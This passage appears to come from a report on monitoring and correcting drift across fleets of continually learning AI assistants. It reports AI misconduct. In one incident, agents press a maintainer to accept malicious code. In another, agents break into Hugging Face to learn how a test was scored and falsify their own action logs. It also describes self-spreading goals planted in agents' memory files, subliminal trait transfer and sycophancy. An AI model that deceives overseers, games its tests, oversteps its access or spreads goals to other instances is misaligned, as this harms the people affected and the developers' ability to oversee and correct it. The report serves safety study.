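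Scores in a fleet also tend to move together, because all instances share a base model, a test and usually a judge. Suppose the judge becomes slightly stricter overnight and every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. At a significance level of 10%, the higher criticism formula then gives about 62, compared with a typical value of 2 or 3 when nothing is wrong. The developer would have to subtract the fleet's median score before applying the formula, and record that shift separately as common drift. Other kinds of dependence need other remedies, and a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), cites versions of the method for correlated scores.

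### Faulty processors in data centres

Companies that run large data centres have been looking for rare outliers among their processors for years. Some processors occasionally compute a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes such faults at Google, which found a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the processing units on a chip. Some cores developed the fault long after installation. The paper also notes that a small change in software can greatly change how often a faulty core causes errors, so a chip may pass checks for years and then fail on a new program.

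*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives later figures from Google. About 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data despite passing the manufacturers' tests. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. Even a chip that Google already knew to be faulty typically gave one wrong output in about 1,200 hours (50 days) of checking.

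For one widely used platform, Mitra and colleagues list how Google found its defective machines. This count includes defects of every kind, and each row contains only machines that the methods above it had missed:

| Method | Share of the defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine starts work | 12% |
| Routine tests afterwards | 29% |
| Forensics, using known warning signs and suspicious events | 49% |
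| Checks built into important services | 10% |

Routine testing therefore missed 59% of the defective machines that were eventually found, and the table leaves out any that are still undetected. The largest share were found through signs of trouble in ordinary operation. For a fleet of assistants, the equivalent signs might be payments that users reverse, or tool calls that fail in unusual ways. These signs are easy to collect, but they usually appear after something has gone wrong.

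At Alibaba Cloud, early tests seem to have caught far more. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than a million processors there. By the figures in a blog summary, *Slient Data Corruption*, tests before production had found about nine in ten of the faulty ones. The gap between 12% and 90% shows that one company's detection rate is a poor guide to another's, but not which company tests better, because they don't count the same faults and may test for different lengths of time.

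Meta tests its machines for silent data corruption on two schedules. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) describes Fleetscanner, which tests machines while they are out of production, and Ripple, which tests them during production. An engineer quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* said that the tests during production would find 70% of the corruption within 15 days. Only the out-of-production tests, which each machine goes through about once every six months, could find the rest. A developer of AI assistants could similarly combine frequent short tests with occasional thorough ones, but would have to accept that some faults last for months.

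Chips that go bad after passing their tests are the closest parallel to drift. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis. Of the chips sent back, 29% failed tests they had previously passed. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in another 36%, so a chip that had malfunctioned at Google could still look sound elsewhere.

Faulty chips are easier to find than drifted assistants in one way, because a calculation has a right answer that an engineer can get by running it on a second chip. Two assistants with different memories, however, may both be right to answer the same request differently. Even when right answers are available, checks miss some errors. According to Bacon, Google's database Spanner detects or prevents corruption caused by hardware several times a week, but for every error it detects, it misses some others.

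### Rare behaviour in AI systems

Comparable figures for AI concern rare behaviour in models that have not learned separately, so they don't measure drift, but they do show how outliers come to light. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber-security exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

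The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and, by subtraction, accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or 21% of its 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The usual error bars would make the 21% look more precise than it is, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

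The agents' activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring, rather than a test designed to find such behaviour, detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then searched all the transcripts and found the other cases. As with Google's processors, a side effect in ordinary operation revealed the problem. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

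A developer might also try to forecast outliers that a sample is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero for a query that has not yet produced a single bad reply. Their method converts each probability p into a score,

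ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

A developer could forecast how bad the worst assistant in a larger fleet would be by treating each assistant as a query. Suppose that among 1,000 tested assistants, the top 1% pay without asking at least 1% of the time and the worst does so 3% of the time. A straight-line forecast assumes that −ln p, where p is the worst assistant's rate, shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in fleet size. The worst assistant would then pay without asking 7% of the time in a fleet of 10,000, 13% in a fleet of 100,000 and 21% in a fleet of a million. This forecast would give the developer a reason to search for such assistants before anyone had seen one.

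The experiment closest to a fleet used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Like an instance's notes, they change how a fixed model behaves. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no sampled prompt had made that answer the more likely one. The researchers also forecast what share of all prompts would make it the more likely one. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

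These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but they depend on the worst cases being extreme versions of ordinary ones. In the fleet of a million, 999,900 assistants never pay without asking, and the other 100 do so because of something the rest don't share. If a sample of 1,000 includes none of those 100, every measurement in it is zero, and the forecast will be zero too. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also did not study what happens when deployment differs from the test, and a fleet that keeps learning will differ from last month's sample. They suggest using the method for continuous monitoring and correcting the forecast with new data, which would suit a fleet better than a single forecast at release.

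Measuring small probabilities by asking the same question many times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which takes less. The researchers steer the model towards harmful replies to make them more common, then correct the count for the steering. This could reduce the compute needed to test each assistant, though the developer would still have to test the right assistants.

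### When a missed outlier matters

If 100 assistants in a million occasionally misname a file, a developer can reasonably leave them alone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalises this judgement in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if a handful of bad decisions would do little harm, so that all that matters is a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

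Christiano argues that in such a situation it is enough to have a good objective and keep training. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but new data correct it before the losses add up. He states the goal as keeping the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from any given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The loss per decision becomes negligible as T grows, but only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. The bound gives no useful guarantee if one bad decision can do irreversible damage. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem.

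Which check a fleet needs depends on the stakes. When stakes are low, the developer cares about the average, so 100 drifted assistants don't matter if they are too few to move it. Drift across many assistants is then the greater worry. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate badly through thousands of small changes that humans don't understand, even if no single decision is important. When stakes are high, a good average isn't reassuring, because one assistant can do serious damage.

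The argument for leaving low-stakes faults to retraining is also weaker for a fleet. Christiano assumes that what the system learns from past decisions improves its future ones. When instances learn separately, the other assistants learn nothing from an incident at one of them unless the developer passes the lesson on. If the developer corrects each of the 100 drifted assistants only after its own first unauthorised payment, the fleet will have 100 incidents in all. Half of the drifted assistants would remain uncorrected after nearly two years, and finding the last would take 14 years on average.

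Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the payments. If a test query costs a tenth of a cent, one full check of the fleet costs $3 million and prevents about 95 incidents, so it pays for itself only if an incident costs more than about $32,000. A firm might run the check if its assistants settle invoices, but not if they only order stationery. It would have to repeat the check as the assistants kept learning. The calculation assumes that the number of drifted assistants stays at 100, but that number will rise if their notes reach other assistants.

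The harm a faulty instance can do depends on what it can affect as well as on the fault. Mitra and colleagues note that a faulty chip does far more damage when it corrupts a security key, because this can make stored data inaccessible. Likewise, a false note that the user approves all payments in advance is harmless in an assistant that has no access to a bank account. It becomes dangerous once someone grants that access, even though the assistant has not changed and would score the same on every test.

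## Drift that passes from one instance to another

So far, we have assumed that each of the 100 drifted assistants drifted because of its own history, and that one assistant's fault did not make another's more likely. This is reasonable for assistants that never read each other's writing, but many do. If one assistant writes in a shared file that all payments are approved in advance, others that read the file may also start paying without asking.

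### How drift can travel

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes direct from indirect channels between instances of AI agents that keep learning after release. In a direct channel, instances write to something that other instances read or learn from. If a firm's assistants all retrieve notes from one memory store, a false note by one can reach all the others. Shared code and files are also direct channels. For example, several copies of Claude Code working on one task may read the same instruction file.

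Drift spreads indirectly through people. A user may paste a description of a chatbot's character into a new chat, or post it on the web, where other users and instances can find it.

A developer may also combine what many instances have learned into one training update for all of them. Averaging across instances dilutes individual drift but preserves drift they all share. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses this difference to find hidden traits in training updates. The method assumes that the task-specific parts of the updates point in unrelated directions and cancel out, while a trait present in every update remains.

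### Goals that include spreading themselves

Most of the drift described so far would spread only by accident, because an assistant that pays without asking has no reason to make others do the same. Some goals, however, do give an assistant a reason to spread them to others. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that such goals are the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to end up consistently working against its developers. His argument has four premises.

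1. A mostly well-behaved AI may adopt a harmful long-term goal in rare situations, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task.
2. Tests before release may include no such situation. The AI then passes them without having to deceive anyone.
3. An instance with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to give other instances the same goal, because more of them would then work towards it.
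4. It has ways to do so. It could leave text in shared code or on the internet. An instance that gained unauthorised access to its developer's systems could also alter other instances' memory files and instructions, or tamper with the servers that run them.

If all four hold, a goal that is very rare at release can become common during deployment, even if the tests before release were accurate.

The third premise matters most because it makes the first few cases a poor guide to later ones. Suppose 99 of the 100 drifted assistants have faults that never spread, and the last has a goal that spreads so that the number of assistants with it doubles every week. After ten weeks, 1,024 assistants have that goal, and the other faults still affect 99. According to the continual-learning essay, Mallen has also argued that most goals involving long-term influence are dangerous, so the drift most likely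 to spread would be among the worst.

Mallen considers this outcome "still quite unlikely" because current AIs are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. He expects these obstacles to weaken soon, and says models are beginning to show signs that they can keep unauthorised copies running inside a company.

Mallen also reviewed the risk reports and similar documents that developers had published with recent models. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Anthropic judged that the model would be noticed fairly quickly because it was not good enough at long, stealthy plans. Mallen largely agrees, but objects that the report's overall risk assessment doesn't mention spread again. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the risk of losing control without mentioning spread, and the documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 contained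 no substantive analysis of that risk. He wants developers to treat spread as a separate risk and to stop assuming that a model's motivations at release will last throughout its deployment.

Mallen considers two replies a developer might make. One is that earlier deployments showed no such spread, so the next, with a slightly more capable model in similar settings, probably won't either. He thinks this would be fairly reasonable if past deployments resembled the next one, but he expects greater capability to be what makes spread possible.

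The other argument is that an AI that isn't planning when to start will make most of its attempts at bad moments, so its developer will catch the early ones. Mallen replies that an AI with no good opportunity might not try at all, which would concentrate attempts where they can succeed. This reply is less convincing for current models, because telling good opportunities from bad ones takes some of the competence that Mallen says they lack.

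### Grok and the spiral personas

For a period in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research's post cites this as a character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. However, copies of one chatbot can also react the same way to similar messages without having read each other's posts. The episode shows that an odd trait can become common in a deployed system, but not how much of this came from one instance influencing another.

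Adele Lopez describes a slower kind of spread in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, based on a search through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found chatbot characters, which she calls spiral personas, that claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Some users helped them spread by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat. Others made "spores", fuller descriptions that let a particular character continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

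Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the start of April, mainly among users of GPT-4o. She suspects that an update OpenAI released on 27 March caused the rise. Users also attribute it to the feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI announced that feature on 10 April, after the rise had begun. A sudden start among users of one model looks more like common drift than like a persona passing from person to person. The seeds and spores would then have spread the drift further.

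Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so her search can't show how often a seed fails or what share of users it affects. Her comparison with parasites is also debatable. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make their behavior misguided altruism. In either case, people choose to pass the text on, so a developer who monitored only traffic between instances would miss it.

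### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cyber-security tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a software repository they all used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the test was scored. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.)

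Few of the other 500 seem to have refused. Among 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, so at most about 50 of the 500 were in this group. The rest were probably absent at the time, since agents started and stopped on different days and many stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined entirely because it considered the attack malicious, and another that avoided the most disruptive actions but carried on with the rest.

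The agents may have behaved alike without persuading each other, since about 95% of them ran on one unreleased research model and all had the same kind of task. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, and by 8 July new agents had set up others, apparently without instructions from their predecessors. But specific techniques did pass between agents. A few agents worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions and shared the method, which then turned up in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

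This was coordination within a test, not long-term drift. The agents ran for hours or days, and most of them aimed for a passing score throughout. Even so, the incident shows how quickly a shared channel can make a sample out of date. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

### Experiments with messages and memory files

Drift can keep spreading for months only if newly affected instances retain what they picked up and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen between agents that meet briefly and then keep nothing of the conversation except what they wrote to files. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds an agent's basic instructions and is loaded at the start of every session.

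The researchers added text to the first agent's SOUL.md telling it to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency, and to get other agents to copy the text. The agent then exchanged messages with a clean agent. The clean agent counted as infected if it saved the text in a form likely to make it spread the text further. Each infected agent then exchanged messages with a new clean agent.

If each meeting infects a clean agent with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/p clean agents. Agents that had saved the text in SOUL.md infected their partner in 55% of meetings, so the number would tend to grow if each met two clean agents. Agents that had saved it in another file infected their partner in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they failed to pass the text on, so each would need to meet six.

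These rates are for texts that an AI system had refined over repeated rounds to make them spread. Even so, spread was fragile:

- Harmful content spread less well than harmless content.
- Messages changed as agents put them into their own words. One text promoting American dominance had become, several agents later, a text about dependence on a type of computer system.
- Agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass the text on.
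- A short warning about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost immune.
- The same methods failed in a simulated social network, and the researchers found no very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If a text or a protective warning works on one instance in a fleet, it may work on most of them, since they all have the same base model.

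The most durable texts contained instructions for agents to copy them word for word. Exact copies would also be easy to find, because a developer who discovered one infected instance could search every other instance's files for the same words.

### Traits that pass without being mentioned

A search for copied words would miss any trait that instances passed on without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen in training, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

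The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, the usual type of adapter. If that is right, full retraining may carry less risk, but giving each instance in a fleet its own adapter would mean using the method that produces the effect. The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found strong transfer between similar ones, so a developer who checked only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one.

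Most instances today have fixed weights, so they could pick up a hidden trait only from what they read. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Thought Virus* (2026) with six agents in a chain. They first tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find which ones made a model more likely to name a given animal as its favourite. The number 613, for example, made one model favour lions. They then told the first agent to love that number and spread its love, let the agents pass messages down the chain, and asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

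All the agents named the animal more often than before, but the effect weakened with distance from the first agent. Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, so the hidden link between a number and an animal explains only part of the increase. A bias that fades at every step won't spread far in a large fleet unless something renews it. However, the link is specific to each model, and all instances in a fleet share that link.

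Redwood Research's post mentions hidden spread as a minor, speculative concern. Mallen expects that any traits current models pass on this way would be either not serious or easy to notice in the models' behaviour, even if the messages carrying them looked innocent.

### Testing while drift spreads

Suppose that one assistant in the fleet of a million picks up a fault that spreads, and the number of drifted assistants doubles every week. Each week the developer tests a fresh random 1% of the fleet, using a test that never errs. At the time of the test in week w, 2^(w−1) assistants have drifted. Adding up all the weeks so far, the developer has had 2^w − 1 chances of 1% each to pick a drifted one. The chance of having found at least one is therefore about

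1 − 0.99^(2^w − 1)

| Week | Drifted assistants at the time of the test | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 14% |
| 6 | 32 | 47% |
| 7 | 64 | 72% |
| 8 | 128 | 92% |
| 9 | 256 | 99% |

Detection becomes very likely around week eight. That week's sample contains only one or two of the 128 drifted assistants. If the developer takes a week to confirm the result, about 250 will have drifted by then. If the fault had stayed in a single assistant, the developer would have needed 69 weeks for an even chance of finding it. Drift is easier to detect when it spreads, but the developer then has many more assistants to correct.

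The number of drifted assistants at detection depends on the share of the fleet that the developer tests each week, not on the fleet's size. Testing 2% instead of 1% brings detection forward by a week and halves that number. A weaker test delays detection. If the fault shows on one payment query in a thousand and the developer gives each sampled assistant only 50 payment queries, the test catches about 5% of the drifted assistants it reaches. The chance of detection is then 86% by week 12, when 2,048 assistants have drifted.

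The weekly doubling is an invented rate that requires each drifted assistant to convert one other per week. At the infection rates Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, each would need about two meetings a week with clean assistants if the text was in SOUL.md, and about six if it was in another file. Personal assistants that work only for their own users might never meet, in which case the number of drifted assistants would not grow. Coding agents that share a project might meet many times a day.

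### Separate histories as protection

Instances that don't influence each other are also less likely to fail together. Suppose 5% of possible histories lead an assistant to pay without asking. If a million assistants learn separately, about 50,000 will have the fault, give or take a few hundred. If they all learn from one shared memory instead, the expected number is still 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that none has the fault and a 5% chance that all do.

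Which fleet is safer depends on the kind of harm. If the worst outcome is every firm's assistant sending out money on the same day, separate learning is much safer, because the 950,000 sound assistants keep working and the developer can compare the faulty ones with them. But if a single faulty assistant can do irreversible damage, separate learning is worse, because the fleet will almost certainly contain one, while a fleet with a shared memory has a 95% chance of containing none.

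Separate learning histories protect instances only against faults that come from those histories, because a weakness in the base model affects every instance, whatever it has learned since. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect planted ideas to survive less easily among more varied agents, but they did not test this, and giving agents distinct personalities did not reliably protect them.

Keeping instances' memories separate would preserve some of this independence, but it would also stop useful lessons from spreading. In the chain experiments, agents that had received the warning often persuaded infected agents to rewrite their instructions and remove the planted text.

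## How a correction reaches instances that no longer share a version

Once a developer has found drift, undoing it can be quick if every user has the same version. In April 2025, OpenAI repaired a bad update to ChatGPT about five days after starting to release it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

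The update generally did well on the standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with other users'. Users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery and could rate it as an improvement. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

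The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That single rollback corrected the model for all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI also says that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so. The rollback replaced the model but left the memories unchanged. Suppose the sycophantic version of ChatGPT had praised a user's weak business plan and stored a note that the plan was exceptional. The restored model would still have read that note in the next chat. If the sycophancy had come entirely from such notes, with different ones for each user, the rollback might have changed very little.

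A new system prompt could have told the model to be wary of its notes, but this kind of fix may be weak. In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, telling the agent to treat stored strategies only as reference material restored little more than a quarter of the refusals it had lost.

### Five remedies

When instances differ, the developer has five main ways to correct them:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it preserves | What it requires |
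|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the base model | Everything the instance has learned | Nothing the instance has learned | A sound base model |
| Rollback to the instance's own snapshot | Everything learned since the snapshot | Earlier learning | A snapshot from before the drift, and the date the drift began |
| Deletion of particular memories | The deleted notes | All other notes | Knowledge of which notes are responsible |
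| Patch to the shared model or instructions | Faults that instances have in common | Notes, though adapters may stop working | One change that suits every instance |
| Patch to each adapter | Ideally, only the fault | Most of what the instance has learned | Access to every adapter, and a test of each result |

Resetting an instance doesn't require knowing why it drifted, but it leaves the cause in place. For example, if a tutor's assistant began to supply exploits because pupils claimed to be security professionals, the pupils can make the same claim after the reset.

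Deletion works well when a single note is responsible and replaying the assistant's tasks has identified it. Habits are harder to delete. The assistant described earlier picks three of last week's notes before each payment and does what most of them record. If 90 of its 100 notes record paying without asking, deleting half of those 90 lowers the share only to 45 out of 55, or 82%, and the habit grows back. The developer would have to delete more than 80 of them to bring the share below 50%, where the habit dies out.

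A change to the shared model or instructions reaches a million instances as easily as one, but it pushes them all in roughly the same direction. A patch that added five points to every instance's refusal rate would repair fleet A, where every instance had drifted by that much. In fleet B, it would raise the refusal rate of the drifted tenth only from 49% to 54%, and it would make the rest needlessly cautious.

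### Snapshots and the date drift began

A rollback preserves more than a reset if the developer can find the last sound snapshot. With 30 daily snapshots, the developer can find it in five tests by checking the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the fault shows on one payment query in a thousand, each test takes about 3,000 queries, so the search takes about 15,000 per assistant. Each test of a drifted snapshot has a 5% chance of missing the fault, in which case the developer would restore a snapshot that contains it.

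Thirty days of snapshots may be too short a history. In the fleet of a million, a drifted assistant goes 1,000 days on average before it first pays without asking. The chance that it does so within 30 days of drifting is 1 − 0.999^30, or 3%. If the developer learned of drift only from such incidents, the oldest snapshot would already contain the fault 97% of the time. Keeping seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly snapshots would extend the history to a year and raise the chance of having one from before the drift from 3% to 31%, although a rollback might then discard up to a month of sound learning.

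Storing thirty daily snapshots for each of a million instances is affordable. The 30 million snapshots take up 300 terabytes at 10 MB each, or 3,000 terabytes at 100 MB each. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the total is $6,000 or $60,000 a month, which is 0.6 or 6 cents per instance.

These sizes apply to adapters. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives 35 MB as the size of a personal adapter for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Notes need far less space. If each assistant has 10,000 words of notes, they take up about 60 KB, so 30 snapshots of every assistant's notes would total less than 2 TB and fit on one disk.

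Testing the snapshots would cost much more than keeping them. At a tenth of a cent per query, testing all 30 million with 3,000 queries each would cost $90 million. So a developer would probably keep the snapshots untested, and test an instance's snapshots only when something had gone wrong with that instance.

A rollback also can't undo actions the instance has already taken, such as sending emails or making payments. If the instance copied a false note into a shared file, it may read that note again after the rollback. Restoring a snapshot could also bring back a private detail that the user had since asked the assistant to forget.

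### When the base model changes under an adapter

Correcting the base model can cause new faults in instances with adapters, because each adapter was trained to work with the old weights. Chen and colleagues measured this effect using adapters personalized to how each of 19 people tagged films. They replaced the base model with a further-trained version of the same design. The old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 users, and by 7.2 points on average. The new model changed 23% of the answers that had been right before.

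They also moved users to the next generation of models, whose different layers and larger vocabulary made the old adapters unusable. Users who started again from a general adapter from the vendor lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy.

*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less severe loss. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on four kinds of text in turn. An old adapter did worse on each resulting model than on the original, but still better than no adapter. They estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters, at four GPU-hours each, would take 8,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, retraining a million adapters would take 4 million GPU-hours.

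The faster method starts from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model, and reaches the required quality up to 8.9 times faster. Even at that speed, updating a million adapters would take about 450,000 GPU-hours. The best mixture weights differed between the two tasks examined, so each adapter may need its own search for them.

Other methods convert an adapter to a new base model without training data. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this for language models and *LoRA-X* (2025) for image generators. Chen and colleagues tried one published conversion method on a pair of Phi models, and it performed poorly before further training.

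Their own method trains a new adapter instead of converting weights. The old personal model tags films from the user's history, and the new adapter learns to reproduce its answers, including the probability it assigned to each tag. Accuracy stayed at its previous level in all three upgrades they tested, and one migration took 38 minutes on a phone.

However, the new adapter also learns any drift that shows in the old model's answers. A developer who replaced the base model to get rid of drift could reintroduce it this way. Copying answers only on harmless tasks would reduce the risk, because the new adapter would learn the user's film tags without training on how the old instance handled payments. This might not remove the risk completely, since models in the subliminal-learning experiments picked up preferences from data that never mentioned them.

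Notes carry over to a new model more easily because any language model can read them. But the new model may act on them differently, as Dabas and colleagues found when they tested eight models.

### One patch for many different models

Patches can work well when there is only one model to correct. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three successive patches for the same model, each to resist a further group of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). On one benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40% to 33%, then to 22% and 15%, while the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2 to 70.2. They attribute the small side effects to the fact that the patches changed the weights mostly in directions the original model hardly uses. Personal adapters may use some of those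 directions, and the experiments didn't include any such adapters.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch on models that had already diverged. They build it once from the base model, then add it to every model that comes from that base. The main version works as follows:

1. They give the base model harmful and harmless prompts, and record its activations in each layer at the end of each prompt.
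2. In each layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, that they associate with safe behaviour.
3. They change certain weight matrices W in that layer by ΔW = s × v(vᵀW), where s sets the strength of the patch.
4. They save the changes as an adapter, which a developer can attach to a fine-tuned model and later remove.

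With s = 0.2, the part of each matrix's output that lies along v becomes 20% larger and the rest stays the same. For the small models, finding the directions took a minute or two on one GPU, and the fine-tuned models needed no further training.

The main study covered 14 models, which were two base models and 12 variants of them. Most of the variants were models that other people had fine-tuned and published, some of them deliberately made unsafe. Han and Takahashi later added four variants of each of two larger models. They scored every model out of 100 on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyber-attacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. The last five columns show how the patch changed the variants' scores:

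| Base model | Variants | Average lost through fine-tuning | Average | Harmful requests | Cyber-attacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.2 | +2.3 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 7.7 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 6.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

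The patch made all four groups safer on average but also made them refuse more harmless requests. This side effect was largest in the 27-billion-parameter models, where the extra refusals and a loss of general ability together slightly outweighed the safety gains. The group averages also obscure the fact that three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B variants got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

The similarity between a variant's own refusal direction and the base model's did not predict which variants the patch helped. Using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts turned one of the three losses, of 1.8 points, into a gain of 0.5. But a developer who adjusted the patch this way for each instance would lose the convenience of one patch for all of them.

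Small differences in these scores are uncertain. The three AI judges all agreed on only 22% of items, and in some groups scores from a single judge would have shown a loss in safety instead of a gain.

In a large fleet, the side effects could easily outweigh the benefit. If a patch made 1% of a million instances worse, it would harm 10,000 to correct 100. It might also suppress useful learning. The security firm's assistant should fulfil 60 exploit requests in 100, and a patch that strengthens refusals would probably make it reject some of them. There is also little reason to expect such a patch to stop an assistant from paying without asking, since that assistant isn't failing to refuse a harmful request. Patching only the instances that have failed a test would avoid most of this harm.

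### Resetting on a schedule

A developer who can't find the drifted instances could reset every instance at regular intervals. Frequent resets waste useful learning, while rare ones leave drift in place for longer. To find the best interval, let:

- T be the number of days between resets
- L be the cost of the learning lost at each reset, such as the user's time spent teaching the assistant again
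- λ be the chance that a sound instance drifts on a given day
- H be the average harm that a drifted instance does per day

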